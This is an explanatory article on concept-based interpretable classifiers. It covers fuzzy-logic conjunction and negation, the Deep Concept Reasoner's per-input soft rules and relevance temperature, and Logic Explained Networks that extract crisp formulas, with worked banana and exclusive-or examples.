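# Fuzzy-logic rules over concepts: how they are learned, how they treat "not" and "very", and how they compare with crisp rules

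## Concepts, rules and degrees of truth

Fuzzy-logic rules over concepts are a way to build a classifier whose decisions people can follow. The classifier scores an input on concepts, which are properties that people have names for, such as "noisy" for a restaurant review or "yellow" for a photograph, and then applies a logical rule to the scores. Each score is a degree of truth between 0 and 1, seldom a plain yes or no, and fuzzy logic extends "and", "or" and "not" to such degrees. Because the extended operations are numerical formulas, gradient descent (the standard procedure for training neural networks) can learn the rule from labelled examples, so nobody has to write it by hand.

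### Two stages and a linear layer

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gave the two-stage design its usual name and form. The classifier computes f(g(x)), where the concept predictor g turns the input x into a list of concept scores and the label predictor f predicts the label from those scores alone. The paper applies this design to two tasks. The first is grading arthritis from knee x-rays using ten clinical findings, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, and the second is distinguishing 200 bird species using 112 attributes, such as wing colour. Training requires examples annotated with both concepts and labels, but at test time the model needs only the input.

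This design lets a person inspect the middle layer and overrule it. A radiologist who recognises that a supposed bone spur is an artefact of the image can correct that one score and see whether the predicted grade changes. The bottleneck can reduce accuracy. It did not do so on the x-rays, but on the birds the three training methods Koh and colleagues tried gave error rates between 19.9% and 24.3%, against 17.5% for an ordinary network.

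For the birds, f was a single linear layer, and *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) finds that most interpretability work still uses a simple linear model for f. A linear layer gives each label a score of the form b + w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + …, where the c's are concept scores, the w's are learned weights and b is a constant. The weights are easy to interpret, since each one shows how strongly a concept counts and in which direction. But a concept's weight stays the same whatever the other concepts' scores are, so a linear layer cannot represent some very simple decisions.

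The standard example of a rule that no linear score can represent is exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two concepts holds. Suppose a linear score were positive in just those cases. When both concepts are absent, the score is b, so b must be zero or less. When only one is present, the score is w₁ + b or w₂ + b, and both of these must be positive. Adding them gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0. Since b is not positive, w₁ + w₂ + b must also be greater than zero. But this is the score when both concepts hold, which XOR requires to be zero or less.

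Turan, Asadulla and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Concept Verifier*, show how much this can reduce accuracy. They generated 5,000 images of coloured shapes, and the first task was to pick out images with an orange square or a blue circle. The second stage received perfect concepts, so no error could come from the first. A linear layer reached 76.6% accuracy, and a neural network with one small hidden layer reached 95.3%. On a second task, picking out images with exactly one blue shape, the linear layer reached 67.7%.

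The limitation is narrower than some published examples suggest. Turan and colleagues also list "three out of five symptoms" as a hard case, but if the rule means at least three, a linear layer can represent it with five weights of 1 and a cut-off at 2.5. *LogicCBMs* (Vemuri, Bellamkonda and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the arctic fox, which has either white or brown fur depending on its environment. If no animal in the data has both, adding the two scores is enough. The linear layer fails only when some inputs have both concepts and need a different label from inputs with just one.

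### Concept embeddings

One solution keeps the linear layer and gives it more information. In *Concept Embedding Models*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022) represent each concept by a vector, the concept embedding. For every input, the network produces two vectors per concept, c⁺ for when the concept is present and c⁻ for when it is absent, and a score p between 0 and 1. The embedding is the mixture p·c⁺ + (1 − p)·c⁻. A person can still intervene. If the network sets p to 0.1 but an expert knows that the concept is present, the expert can set p to 1, which replaces the mixture with c⁺.

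A truth degree is a single number with a fixed meaning, so a 0.3 for "noisy" measures only how noisy the place is. An embedding, by contrast, has many unnamed coordinates. *Interpretable Neural-Symbolic Concept Reasoning* (Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a vector for "yellow" that begins 2.3, 0.3, −3.5, and nobody can say what the 2.3 measures. Since the network computes c⁺ and c⁻ from the whole input, they can carry information beyond the concept, including the answer to an exclusive or, which the linear layer then only has to read off. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues report that embeddings raise accuracy by up to 45% over models with one number per concept, with the largest gain on a synthetic dataset whose concepts leave out information that the label depends on.

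Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, have more reservations about this trade-off. They class embeddings as a "sidechannel", a route from input to label that bypasses the concepts, and they count every sidechannel as uninterpretable. They point out that a model with a linear second stage will rely on its sidechannel even when the concepts are sufficient for the task, because the linear layer cannot combine them properly. Label information that passes through the sidechannel, outside the concepts' meaning, is called leakage, and it affects whether a rule explains a prediction.

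### Literals and rules

The alternative is to replace the linear layer with a logical rule. In a toy example from Barbiero and colleagues, something is a banana if it is yellow and not round. "Soft" is also in the vocabulary but is not in the rule, because bananas can be soft or hard. A literal is a concept or its negation, so "yellow" and "not round" are both literals. A concept's role is whether it appears plainly or negated, and its relevance is whether it counts in the rule at all. A conjunction joins literals with "and" and is true when all of them are true. A disjunction joins its parts with "or" and is true when at least one of them is true.

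A rule in disjunctive normal form is a disjunction of conjunctions of literals. For example, exclusive or, which the linear layer cannot represent, becomes "(A and not B) or (not A and B)". Every yes-or-no function of yes-or-no concepts has such a form. To find it, one can go through all combinations of concept values, write a conjunction for each combination that should come out true, and join the conjunctions with "or". The resulting rule can be very long, however. Koh and colleagues' 112 bird attributes allow about 5 × 10³³ combinations, so a useful learner has to find a short rule without tabulating them all.

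Negation is necessary here because a rule built only from plain concepts, "and" and "or" can never switch from true to false when another concept becomes true. Such a rule could not reject the case where A and B both hold. In *Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models* (2026), experts write the rules by hand and can likewise include absent concepts as well as present ones.

### "And", "or" and "not" by degrees

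The rules so far have been crisp, meaning that their concepts and outputs are either true or false. A soft rule has the same form, but its inputs and output are degrees of truth. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Fuzzy Logic*, this approach grew out of Lotfi Zadeh's 1965 theory of fuzzy sets, and its main assumption is truth-functionality, which means that the degree of a compound statement depends only on the degrees of its parts.

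That leaves open which function to use. A fuzzy "and" is normally a t-norm, a function of two degrees of truth that meets four conditions. The order of the parts doesn't matter, and neither does their grouping. Raising the degree of one part never lowers the result. Joining a statement to a completely true one leaves its degree unchanged. The three basic t-norms are the minimum (also called the Gödel t-norm), the product, and the one named after the Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz. Every other continuous t-norm can be built from pieces of these three. Each has a matching "or". For "not", learned rules generally use the standard negation, which turns x into 1 − x, although logicians derive a different "not" from the minimum and the product.

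For example, the concept predictor might give a restaurant review 0.8 for "good food" and 0.3 for "noisy", and the rule might be "recommended if good food and not noisy". Standard negation makes "not noisy" 0.7. The table gives the formulas and their results for this review, with the "or" of the same two literals for comparison.

| Version | x and y | x or y | good food and not noisy | good food or not noisy |
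|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | min(x, y) | max(x, y) | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Product | x · y | x + y − x · y | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| Łukasiewicz | max(0, x + y − 1) | min(1, x + y) | 0.5 | 1 |

With the minimum, the literal with the lowest truth value determines the result. Good food could drop from 0.8 to 0.75 and the recommendation would stay at 0.7, which affects training. With the product, every shortfall lowers the result. Łukasiewicz's version adds the shortfalls. The food is 0.2 short of fully good and the quiet is 0.3 short of complete, so the conjunction is 0.5 short of fully true.

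When all the degrees are 0 or 1, the three versions agree with ordinary logic. At intermediate degrees they can differ widely, especially in longer rules. A conjunction of ten literals, each true to degree 0.9, has degree 0.9 under the minimum, about 0.35 under the product and 0 under Łukasiewicz. The t-norm is therefore part of a soft rule's meaning, and a printed rule is incomplete without it.

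Rewriting a soft rule can change its result, even when the two forms are equivalent in ordinary logic. Vemuri and colleagues compute exclusive or directly, as a + b − 2ab, which gives 0.62 for degrees of 0.8 and 0.3. Writing exclusive or in disjunctive normal form and applying the product formulas step by step gives about 0.59.

### How noisy, or how likely to be noisy?

A number between 0 and 1 can also be read as a probability instead of a truth degree. As a truth degree, the 0.3 means that the restaurant is somewhat noisy. People now and then have to raise their voices, and further visits would not change that. As a probability, it means that, given a review that hardly mentions sound, there is a 30% chance that the restaurant counts as noisy, and one visit might settle the question. *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics* (2025) makes the same distinction with temperature: under probabilistic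 logic the world itself is crisp, either hot or not hot, and the number applies to the possibilities.

Truth degrees and probabilities also combine differently. Cintula, Fermüller and Noguera (2021), in *Notes to Fuzzy Logic*, observe that truth degrees cannot be probabilities, because the probabilities of two events do not determine the probability that both occur. In the restaurant example, if the food has a 0.8 chance of counting as good and the place a 0.7 chance of counting as not noisy, the chance of both lies anywhere from 0.5 to 0.7, depending on how the two are related, and is 0.56 if they are independent. These numbers match the ones in the table, where Łukasiewicz's formula gives the lowest possible probability, the minimum gives the highest, and the product gives the value under independence. The two interpretations are easy to confuse because a fuzzy conjunction looks just like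 a probability calculation with a built-in assumption about dependence.

Degrees of truth and probabilities do get mixed up. Most concept predictors end in a sigmoid, a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Koh and colleagues treat this value as the probability that the concept is present. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call models with sigmoid scores "Fuzzy" and in the same passage define the score as a probability. Barbiero and colleagues train one of Espinosa Zarlenga's models and use its scores as truth degrees. *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2024) describes fuzzy methods in general as turning independent probability distributions into fuzzy truth values. *The DeepLog Neurosymbolic Machine* (2025) assigns vagueness to fuzzy logic and uncertainty to probability, and concludes that neurosymbolic AI, the field that combines neural networks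 with logic, often uses fuzzy logic in a "relatively naive" way.

The usual training favours the probabilistic interpretation. Annotations are mostly yes or no, and the standard loss function rewards a network for matching how often inputs of a given kind carry the label "yes". This signal doesn't measure how noisy a noisy restaurant is. What the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls voting semantics partly solves this by defining the degree of a statement as the share of people who would accept it. If annotators split over borderline restaurants, label frequencies will then roughly follow degree. But Koh and colleagues, for instance, cleaned their bird attributes by majority vote within each species, which removes the disagreement.

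Truth degrees in the strict sense are easier to obtain when the input is a measurement. *What Do Differentiable Rule Learners Need?* (Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez, 2026) works mainly with tables of data, and in one of its examples a person aged 27 is "young" to degree 0.92. The degree is below 1 because the word "young" is vague, not because the age is in doubt.

### Three views of what the rule should be

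Designers usually fix the form of the second stage before training, as De Santis, Ciravegna and colleagues (2026) note in *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts*, and there are three competing views of what it should be. Barbiero and colleagues' Deep Concept Reasoner (DCR) writes a soft rule for each input, choosing the literals from embeddings and computing the result from truth degrees. Others want crisp rules that a person can list and check before using the classifier. Logic Explained Networks, for example, derive such rules from a truth table of concepts rounded to true or false. In Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez's approach, each short rule adds signed points to a label's score in proportion to the rule's truth degree, so no single rule decides the label. These views differ partly over whether 1 − x captures "not" and whether any such formula captures "very". They also differ over whether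 a rule explains a prediction when the model used uninterpretable vectors to write it, and over how much accuracy and meaning change when truth degrees are rounded to true or false.

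## Soft rules written anew for each input

Barbiero and colleagues designed the Deep Concept Reasoner (DCR) to keep the accuracy of concept embeddings without basing predictions on their unnamed coordinates. Its neural networks use the embeddings only to generate a rule for each input. DCR then makes its prediction by evaluating that rule on the concepts' truth degrees.

### Separate jobs for embeddings and truth degrees

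The *Deep Concept Reasoning tutorial* from PyTorch Explain, DCR's software library, demonstrates the idea on exclusive or. It first trains a linear layer on concept embeddings. This layer gets nearly every test case right, but nobody can tell from its weights how it uses the embeddings. The tutorial then replaces it with a reasoning layer, which receives the embeddings and the truth degrees as separate inputs and can print the rule behind each prediction, such as "not A and not B".

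A decision tree over embeddings would not solve the problem, because its rules would have a logical form but use conditions that mean nothing to the reader, such as "coordinate 7 is above 2.3". In a DCR rule, every term is a concept with a name and a truth degree. Barbiero and colleagues conclude that the user has "full knowledge and control" over the step from concepts to label. This claim doesn't cover the earlier step, in which a network produces the concept scores from an image.

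Barbiero, Marra and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Interpretable Reasoning*, give the general argument for this kind of design, which they call "neural generation and interpretable execution". They consider a system interpretable to a user if the user can interact with it and accurately predict its outputs. A complete check would have to cover every combination of concepts, and 30 yes-or-no concepts have more than a billion. They make the check manageable by looking at one step at a time, since a person can understand a step without understanding what came before it, as people use thermostats without knowing electronics. They also propose dividing a complicated system into simple parts and showing the user which part is active. Their example is a thermostat with 365 knobs, only one of which works on any given day, and a light that shows which one.

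A DCR rule covers only one input, so it can be shorter than a formula that covers all inputs. For exclusive or, the general formula needs two conjunctions, but the rule for a single input needs only one, such as "A and not B". However, a user who knows a new input's concepts can't predict the output until they see the rule that the networks write for it.

### From embedding to prediction

DCR builds one conjunction of literals for each input and each possible label, using two small neural networks per label. The role network turns a concept's embedding into a number between 0 and 1, where 1 means the concept appears without negation and 0 means it appears negated. The relevance network turns the same embedding into another number between 0 and 1, where 1 means the concept counts fully and 0 means it doesn't count at all. Both networks process one embedding at a time and apply the same weights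 to every concept, so a trained DCR can accept concepts that were not in its training set if it is given their embeddings and truth degrees.

The next step is to compute the truth degree of each literal. If the role is 1, the literal should have the concept's own truth degree c, and if the role is 0, it should have 1 − c. Barbiero and colleagues get both results from a single operation, fuzzy equivalence, which measures how far the role and the concept agree. "Role if and only if concept" means "if role then concept, and if concept then role". DCR computes "if A then B" as "not A, or B", and it uses the minimum for "and", the maximum for "or" and 1 − x for "not". This gives

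literal = min( max(1 − role, c), max(1 − c, role) ).

Under this formula, the literal is above 0.5 when the role and the concept are on the same side of 0.5, and below 0.5 when they are on opposite sides. Its distance from 0.5 is the smaller of their two distances. For example, a role of 0.9 and a concept of 0.7 are 0.4 and 0.2 above 0.5, so the literal is 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7.

A role or concept at exactly 0.5 therefore fixes the literal at 0.5, whatever the other number is. If the role network gives "soft" and "not soft" equal weight, a completely soft fruit and a completely hard one get the same literal. The formula is symmetric in the two numbers, so an indefinite role limits the literal as much as an indefinite concept does.

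Relevance comes in through an implication, "if the concept is relevant, then its literal holds":

contribution = max(1 − relevance, literal).

At relevance 0 the contribution is 1, which has no effect on a conjunction. At relevance 1 the contribution is the literal itself. In between, the contribution is at least 1 − relevance. The degree of the label is the minimum of all the contributions, so a concept with relevance 0.3 can never lower it below 0.7. One sentence in the paper swaps the example relevances for "soft" and "yellow", but the paper's formula and worked examples agree with this reading.

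The paper's banana example uses only zeros and ones. The table below uses intermediate values for a fruit that is soft, not very round and fairly yellow.

| Concept | Truth degree | Role | Literal | Relevance | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| soft | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| round | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| yellow | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

For "round", the role of 0.1 means "not round", and the fruit is round only to degree 0.2. The literal is min(max(0.9, 0.2), max(0.8, 0.1)) = min(0.9, 0.8) = 0.8. "Soft" has an undecided literal of 0.5, but its low relevance raises its contribution to 0.9. The minimum of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 is 0.7, the value contributed by "yellow", so the fruit is a banana to degree 0.7. With only the clearly relevant concepts included, the rule is "banana if not round and yellow".

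A lemon with 0.8 for "round" and 0.9 for "yellow" would score 0.2 under the banana's roles and relevances, because the literal "not round" drops to 0.2. But the lemon has its own embeddings, so DCR would generate a new rule for it, and the architecture doesn't require that rule to resemble the banana's. The rule generator can therefore bypass the meaning of the concepts. For example, the role network might output "round" for the lemon where it output "not round" for the banana.

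Gradient descent can train all of this because the role and relevance networks are differentiable, as are minimum and maximum except at isolated points. For most of their experiments, Barbiero and colleagues first trained a Concept Embedding Model and then trained DCR on the embeddings and truth degrees it produced. The tutorial trains both parts together, minimizing the concept error plus half the label error.

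### How many concepts enter the rule

A rule with fewer literals is easier to read. To keep rules short, DCR scores each concept's relevance in comparison with the others. The relevance network first gives each concept a raw score. A softmax, a standard function that turns a list of scores into positive shares adding up to 1, converts these scores, and g is the natural logarithm of a concept's share. The relevance is then

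relevance = σ(g − τ · mean of all g),

where σ is the sigmoid function and τ is a setting that the user chooses, which the authors call the temperature.

At τ = 1, a concept whose raw score is above the average gets a relevance above 0.5, and one whose score is below the average gets less. If all scores are equal, every relevance is 0.5, which Barbiero and colleagues describe as selecting half of the concepts. With only two concepts, the relevances always add up to 1. This is a problem for exclusive or, which needs both concepts to count fully and so requires τ above 1.

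The next table shows how τ affects the banana example. The softmax shares are 0.8% for "soft", 68.6% for "round" and 30.5% for "yellow", and the truth degrees and roles are unchanged. A τ of about 1.22 would reproduce the relevances of 0.1, 0.9 and 0.8 used above.

| τ | Relevance of soft | Relevance of round | Relevance of yellow | Banana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.46 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
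| 1 | 0.07 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.63 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The last row matters because Barbiero and colleagues report using a setting of 100 for the three synthetic datasets, for CelebA (photographs of celebrities' faces) and for Mutagenicity (molecules that may cause genetic mutations). In the printed formula, this setting makes practically every concept relevant, whatever the network has learned. Every g is the logarithm of a share, so it can't be positive. With k concepts, each g is therefore at least the sum of them all, which is k times their mean. The mean is negative, so subtracting 100 times the mean always gives a positive number when k is below 100. This number, which enters the sigmoid, is at least (100 − k) · ln k, or about 68 for two concepts, 107 for three and 238 for thirty. The sigmoid of 68 differs from 1 by about 3 parts in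 10³⁰, which ordinary computer arithmetic rounds to exactly 1. The slope of the sigmoid is then zero as well, so the relevance network gets no signal to learn from.

The later library PyTorch Concepts uses the same formula as the paper, according to its *Source code for torch_concepts.nn.functional*. According to PyTorch Concepts' *torch_concepts.nn.functional.soft_select*, a higher temperature selects more concepts and a lower one selects fewer. A setting of 100 therefore switches off the competition among concepts rather than pushing strongly towards short rules.

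The rule lengths that Barbiero and colleagues report only partly match the printed formula, which should include every available concept when τ is 100. On the synthetic datasets, the average rule does include every concept: two out of two for exclusive or and Dot, and three out of three for Trigonometry. But the average rule has 13.57 literals on Mutagenicity, which has 30 concepts, and exactly 1 on CelebA, which has three. For these two datasets, the researchers must have used another setting, another version of the formula or another way of counting. In a separate experiment on bird photographs, they varied τ between 0.1 and 10, a range in which it can work as intended.

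If every relevance is 1, the role network must also handle irrelevant concepts. Whether a banana is soft should not matter, but the "soft" literal now counts in full, and if its role is undecided, it holds the output at 0.5. To score both soft and hard bananas highly, the role network must produce "soft" for the soft ones and "not soft" for the hard ones. Both rules would then contain a concept that is irrelevant to being a banana.

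### Global formulas and counterfactuals

DCR can also merge its individual rules to show how the model treats a label in general. It collects the rules generated for the training examples, rounds their soft values to true or false, and joins the rules for each label with "or". For exclusive or, the inputs labelled "false" give "(not A and not B) or (A and B)". The tutorial's version also counts the examples that produced each conjunction, and its sample entry for "not A and not B" has a count of 94. A conjunction with a very low count may have arisen by chance.

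The merged formula summarises past rules, and the model doesn't use it to make predictions. It can omit combinations of concepts that the training data lacked. It can also list the same conjunction under two labels if DCR assigned different labels to inputs with the same concepts. Barbiero and colleagues therefore call it an approximation of the model's global behaviour.

The individual rule also helps to find a counterfactual, a similar case in which the prediction would be different. The procedure inverts the concepts' truth values one after another, from most to least relevant, until the prediction changes. For the banana in the first table, "round" comes first with a relevance of 0.9. Changing its truth degree from 0.2 to 0.8 lowers the literal to 0.2, and the banana score falls from 0.7 to 0.2. The explanation would be that the fruit would not count as a banana if it were round.

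This search works well only if the relevances differ. When all of them are 1, the ranking doesn't show which concept to try first. The order matters somewhat less because a conjunction takes the minimum over its literals, so clearly inverting any one fully relevant literal is enough to lower a true conjunction's value, as long as the rule stays the same. But the prediction changes only when another label overtakes the first, which can require inverting more concepts. One of the paper's CelebA examples inverts all three.

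### Accuracy when embeddings carry more than the concepts

Barbiero and colleagues tested DCR on six datasets, repeating each experiment with five random starting points. They compared it with logistic regression and decision trees, which are easy to interpret, with XGBoost, which combines many trees and is hard to interpret, and with a neural network from which one can extract local rules. Each of these models had one version using truth degrees and one using embeddings. They counted only the versions with truth degrees as interpretable. They measured ROC AUC, the chance that a model scores a random example of a class higher than a random example outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

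Barbiero and colleagues' best-known result, stated in their abstract, is an improvement of up to 25% over interpretable models. The gain is largest on Dot and CelebA, and they explain that in both cases the truth degrees lack information by construction.

In Dot, the input describes two random arrows in a plane. Each concept records whether one of the arrows points broadly the same way as a fixed reference arrow, and the label records whether the two random arrows point broadly the same way as each other. The concepts don't determine the label, because two arrows can each lie 80 degrees from the reference, on opposite sides of it, and so be 160 degrees apart. Even with perfect yes-or-no concepts, no fixed rule can be right more than 75% of the time. To do much better, a model needs more information about the arrows, which DCR can get from the embeddings when it writes the rule.

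The CelebA test changes the concepts between training and use. All models were trained on the three most frequent facial attributes and tested on the third, fourth and fifth, so only one concept stayed the same. This was meant to imitate a practical situation in which the available concepts are related to the old ones but not identical, as "beard" is to "moustache". The interpretable baselines performed close to chance, while DCR still generalised well.

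This is an advantage of networks that process one concept embedding at a time. The test is very hard for the other models, which need a fixed list of inputs, so the gaps were filled with zeros. If each attribute keeps its own place in the list, a logistic regression has learned weights for two attributes that are now always zero, and two others appear in places that were always zero during training, so it could hardly do well. DCR receives embeddings that a previously trained network computed from the photograph, and these can contain information about the missing attributes. The result supports using DCR when the vocabulary changes, but it doesn't show that DCR's rules are 25% better when all the models use the same adequate concepts.

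The baseline decision trees and logistic regression also improved in most cases when they were given embeddings. Much of DCR's advantage over the interpretable models therefore comes from the extra information, as the paper states. DCR adds a way to use this information while keeping the terms of the rule readable.

### Handwritten digits without concept labels

MNIST-Addition tests whether DCR can find rules when the concepts have no labels. The dataset has 30,000 pairs of images of handwritten digits, and each pair is labelled only with its sum. DCR has 20 concepts, one for each of the ten possible digits in each image, and there are 19 possible sums. It has to learn both which digits the images show and how digits combine to give the sum.

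| System | Receives the rules of addition | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | yes | 97.2% |
| DCR | no | 97.4% |
| Embed2Sym | yes | 97.7% |
| DeepStochLog | yes | 97.9% |
| Logic Tensor Networks | yes | 98.0% |

DCR's accuracy is within one percentage point of the best system, although the other four receive the correct rules and only have to learn to recognise digits. Barbiero and colleagues also list the merged rules from 10,000 training examples. The list contains all 100 correct combinations of two digits, including both ways of making 17. It also contains one wrong rule, that 3 and 6 make 8. A reader would spot this easily, because the rule has a count of 1, against 89 for the correct rule that 3 and 6 make 9.

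This is the best evidence that DCR can recover a known set of rules, but the researchers had to modify the model to get it. Without labels for individual digits, nothing forces the concept scores to be definite, so the network could encode the digit in the whole pattern of ten intermediate scores. To prevent this, the researchers added a sampling step (a Gumbel-softmax) that makes each image count as exactly one digit. They also trained a second predictor that sees only the concept scores, which encourages the network to store the information in those scores and not just in the embeddings. Even so, a person had to work out afterwards which concept corresponded to which digit.

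Because of the modifications, the result comes from nearly crisp concepts. Addition also suits DCR's rule form unusually well, because a single conjunction of two plain concepts always determines the sum.

### Checking the rules against known answers

For exclusive or, where the right rules are easy to state, DCR found all four. The rounded rules differed from the soft ones in at most 0.02% of cases.

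DCR's apparent success on the Trigonometry dataset is harder to assess. Each example has three hidden numbers, and the concepts A, B and C record whether each number is positive. The label records whether the first two numbers add up to more than zero. Barbiero and colleagues list "A and B and C" as the true rule for a positive sum and report that DCR found it. But the third number doesn't affect the sum, so C doesn't belong in the rule, and "A and B" would be enough. An irrelevant literal is to be expected if the setting of 100 makes every concept relevant. Comparing DCR's rule with the listed one can't reveal the mistake, because both contain C.

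The concepts of this dataset don't fully determine the label either. In half of all cases, one of the first two numbers is positive and the other is negative, so the sum may have either sign. The paper's table of errors includes four mistakes from Trigonometry, and in all four the first concept is false and the second is true. The paper attributes these mistakes to wrongly predicted concepts, but the concepts may instead have been correct and not enough to determine the label. A reader couldn't tell from the rule which of these had happened.

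In one case in the same table, the rule for exclusive or was correct and the given label was wrong. Barbiero and colleagues take this as a sign that DCR found an error in the data. It may be, but their generator computes the label directly from the concepts, by checking whether each coordinate exceeds 0.5. The same mismatch would appear if a coordinate was just above 0.5 and the concept predictor put it just below.

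The Mutagenicity dataset, which contains 4,337 molecules in the form of graphs, has no labelled concepts and no official rules for comparison. The concepts came from a neural network trained to predict which molecules cause mutations. Its internal representations of atoms were grouped into 30 clusters, which served as the concepts. People can recognise some of the clusters as chemical structures. Many of DCR's rules for mutagenic molecules contained groups such as phenols and dimethylamines, which can be highly toxic in combination. That makes the rules chemically plausible, but it is a much weaker check than the one on digits, because nobody knows how many of the other literals are correct. The rules are also long, averaging 13.57 literals, compared with 4.84 for a decision tree that uses truth degrees.

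### Stability and counterfactual tests

An explanation is of little use if it changes whenever the input changes slightly. Barbiero and colleagues made small random changes to inputs that left the prediction the same, and measured how much the explanation changed. They compared DCR with LIME, which explains a complex model, here XGBoost, by fitting a simple one around a single input. Each score sums the changes in explanation over increasingly large changes to the input, so lower is better. DCR scored 0.000 on exclusive or, Trigonometry and Mutagenicity, while LIME scored 0.984, 0.013 and 1.900 respectively.

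On Dot, DCR scored 0.165, about level with the neural network with local rules at 0.148, while LIME was less stable at 0.592. The uncertainty is larger than the score for DCR, about as large or larger for the network with local rules, and only slightly smaller for LIME. Logistic regression scores zero on every dataset because it uses one fixed formula, and the paper treats decision trees the same way. DCR could in principle write a different rule for every input, and its low scores on three datasets rule out that worry. They don't show that the stable rule is the right one, as the superfluous literal in Trigonometry illustrates.

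The counterfactual test measured how quickly a model loses confidence in its prediction as more concepts are inverted, starting with those the explanation ranks highest. A low score means that the highest-ranked concepts matter to the prediction. The table shows the average scores.

| Dataset | Decision tree | Logistic regression | LIME on XGBoost | XGBoost | DCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive or | 0.339 | 0.992 | 0.674 | 0.680 | 0.344 |
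| Trigonometry | 0.395 | 0.451 | 0.424 | 0.739 | 0.255 |
| Dot | 0.443 | 0.530 | 0.450 | 0.804 | 0.394 |
| Mutagenicity | 0.185 | 0.347 | 0.249 | 0.924 | 0.705 |

In the results from Barbiero and colleagues, DCR has the lowest score on two of the four datasets and is practically tied with the decision tree on the exclusive-or dataset, though they say it is lowest on three. The uncertainties are again large, at around 0.4 to 0.5 for DCR, so small differences mean little.

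On Mutagenicity, by contrast, DCR scores 0.705, and only XGBoost does worse. The paper describes DCR's confidence there as "a bit higher" than that of the interpretable models, but the score is about twice that of logistic regression and nearly four times that of the decision tree. The paper's explanation is that the rules give many concepts equal relevance. This agrees with what the formula does at a setting of 100, where the relevances can't indicate which concept to change first. Mutagenicity is also the only one of the four datasets with more than three concepts, so it is the only one where a good ranking could save a user much work.

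### Admitted limits and computing costs

Barbiero and colleagues acknowledge several limits of DCR. The merged formula may not match the model's exact reasoning, which is a problem for users who need a precise account of the model's overall behaviour. Rules can become long when it takes many concepts to tell two labels apart, although the researchers think this seldom happens in practice. DCR also needs good concept embeddings, and therefore either annotated data or a reliable way to discover concepts. The researchers consider logistic regression sufficient for simple tasks, and they say systems such as DeepProbLog may be more stable when people already know the complete rules.

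In the original DCR paper's test on bird photographs, with 10 to 150 concepts, computing time at first grew in proportion to the number of concepts and then levelled off. Turan and colleagues later trained DCR with a vocabulary of about 10,000 concepts. It could be trained on two smaller image datasets, but on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, a single pass through the data would have taken more than three days.

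Later models still use a network to choose a readable calculation for each input, but they change the options. De Santis and colleagues allow other mathematical expressions besides logical rules. In *Interpretable Concept-Based Memory Reasoning*, Debot, Barbiero and colleagues (2024) restrict the network to a fixed set of learned rules, so that people can verify the rules before using the model.

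## Crisp rules that can be listed and checked in advance

DCR shows users a rule only after it receives an input, which is too late for a hospital or regulator that must decide beforehand whether to trust the classifier. If the rules are crisp and few, people can read them all before deployment, correct the bad ones and prove that certain mistakes cannot happen on any input. *Interpretable Concept-Based Memory Reasoning* criticises DCR because experts can neither add their own rules nor verify how the model behaves in general.

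Reading even a single formula can help someone spot a bias in the training data. *Logic Explained Networks* (Ciravegna, Barbiero and colleagues, 2021) gives the example "wolf if and only if snow and tree". Such a formula might get most test photographs right, but anyone who reads it will suspect that the training photographs showed wolves mainly in snowy woods.

### How a network becomes a formula

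Logic Explained Networks (LENs) are neural networks that take concept scores between 0 and 1 and predict labels. A LEN can be the classifier or learn to imitate another classifier that people can't interpret. After training, a fixed procedure derives a formula for each label from the network's inputs and outputs.

The formula is readable only if it contains few concepts, so the network must learn to rely on few. Ciravegna and colleagues penalise large weights during training and then prune the network. Their strictest method leaves each neuron only a few incoming connections, which greatly reduces accuracy. A milder method removes a concept if its weights are less than half as large as those of the strongest concept.

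In *Entropy-based Logic Explanations of Neural Networks*, Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues (2021) build this selection into the network's first layer. For each label, they add up the absolute values of the weights that leave each concept. A softmax with temperature τ turns these totals into shares, and dividing every share by the largest one gives each concept a relevance between 0 and 1. The layer multiplies each concept's score by its relevance before using it.

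Suppose the totals for "banana" are 0.5 for "soft", 2.0 for "round" and 1.8 for "yellow". At τ = 1 the shares are 0.11, 0.49 and 0.40, and the relevances are 0.22, 1 and 0.82. The formula includes only concepts with a relevance of at least 0.5, so it omits "soft". In general, it includes a concept if the concept's total is within about 0.69τ of the largest total.

The "entropy" in the title is a penalty for spreading the shares evenly. It equals the sum of −share · ln(share), which is 0 when one concept has the entire share. The three shares above give 0.96, close to the maximum of 1.10 for three equal shares, so training would push the network to concentrate the shares on fewer concepts. The setting λ controls the weight of the penalty relative to accuracy.

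The procedure then builds a truth table. It runs many examples through the trained network, rounds the concept scores and the output at 0.5, and keeps only the columns of the relevant concepts. A banana with scores of 0.9 for "soft", 0.2 for "round" and 0.7 for "yellow" becomes the row "not round, yellow", with the output "true". A firmer banana produces the same row. A lemon produces "round, yellow", with the output "false".

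The rows with a true output, joined with "or", make up the label's formula in disjunctive normal form. In an example from Ciravegna and colleagues, the inputs (0.2, 0.7) and (0.6, 0.3) give "not A and B" and "A and not B", which together make exclusive or. Real data may produce many more rows, some of them due to outliers, so Barbiero and colleagues rank the conjunctions by how many examples support each and add them one by one until the formula's accuracy on separate validation data stops improving. Standard algorithms can then simplify the formula, for instance from "(person and nose) or (not person and nose)" to "nose".

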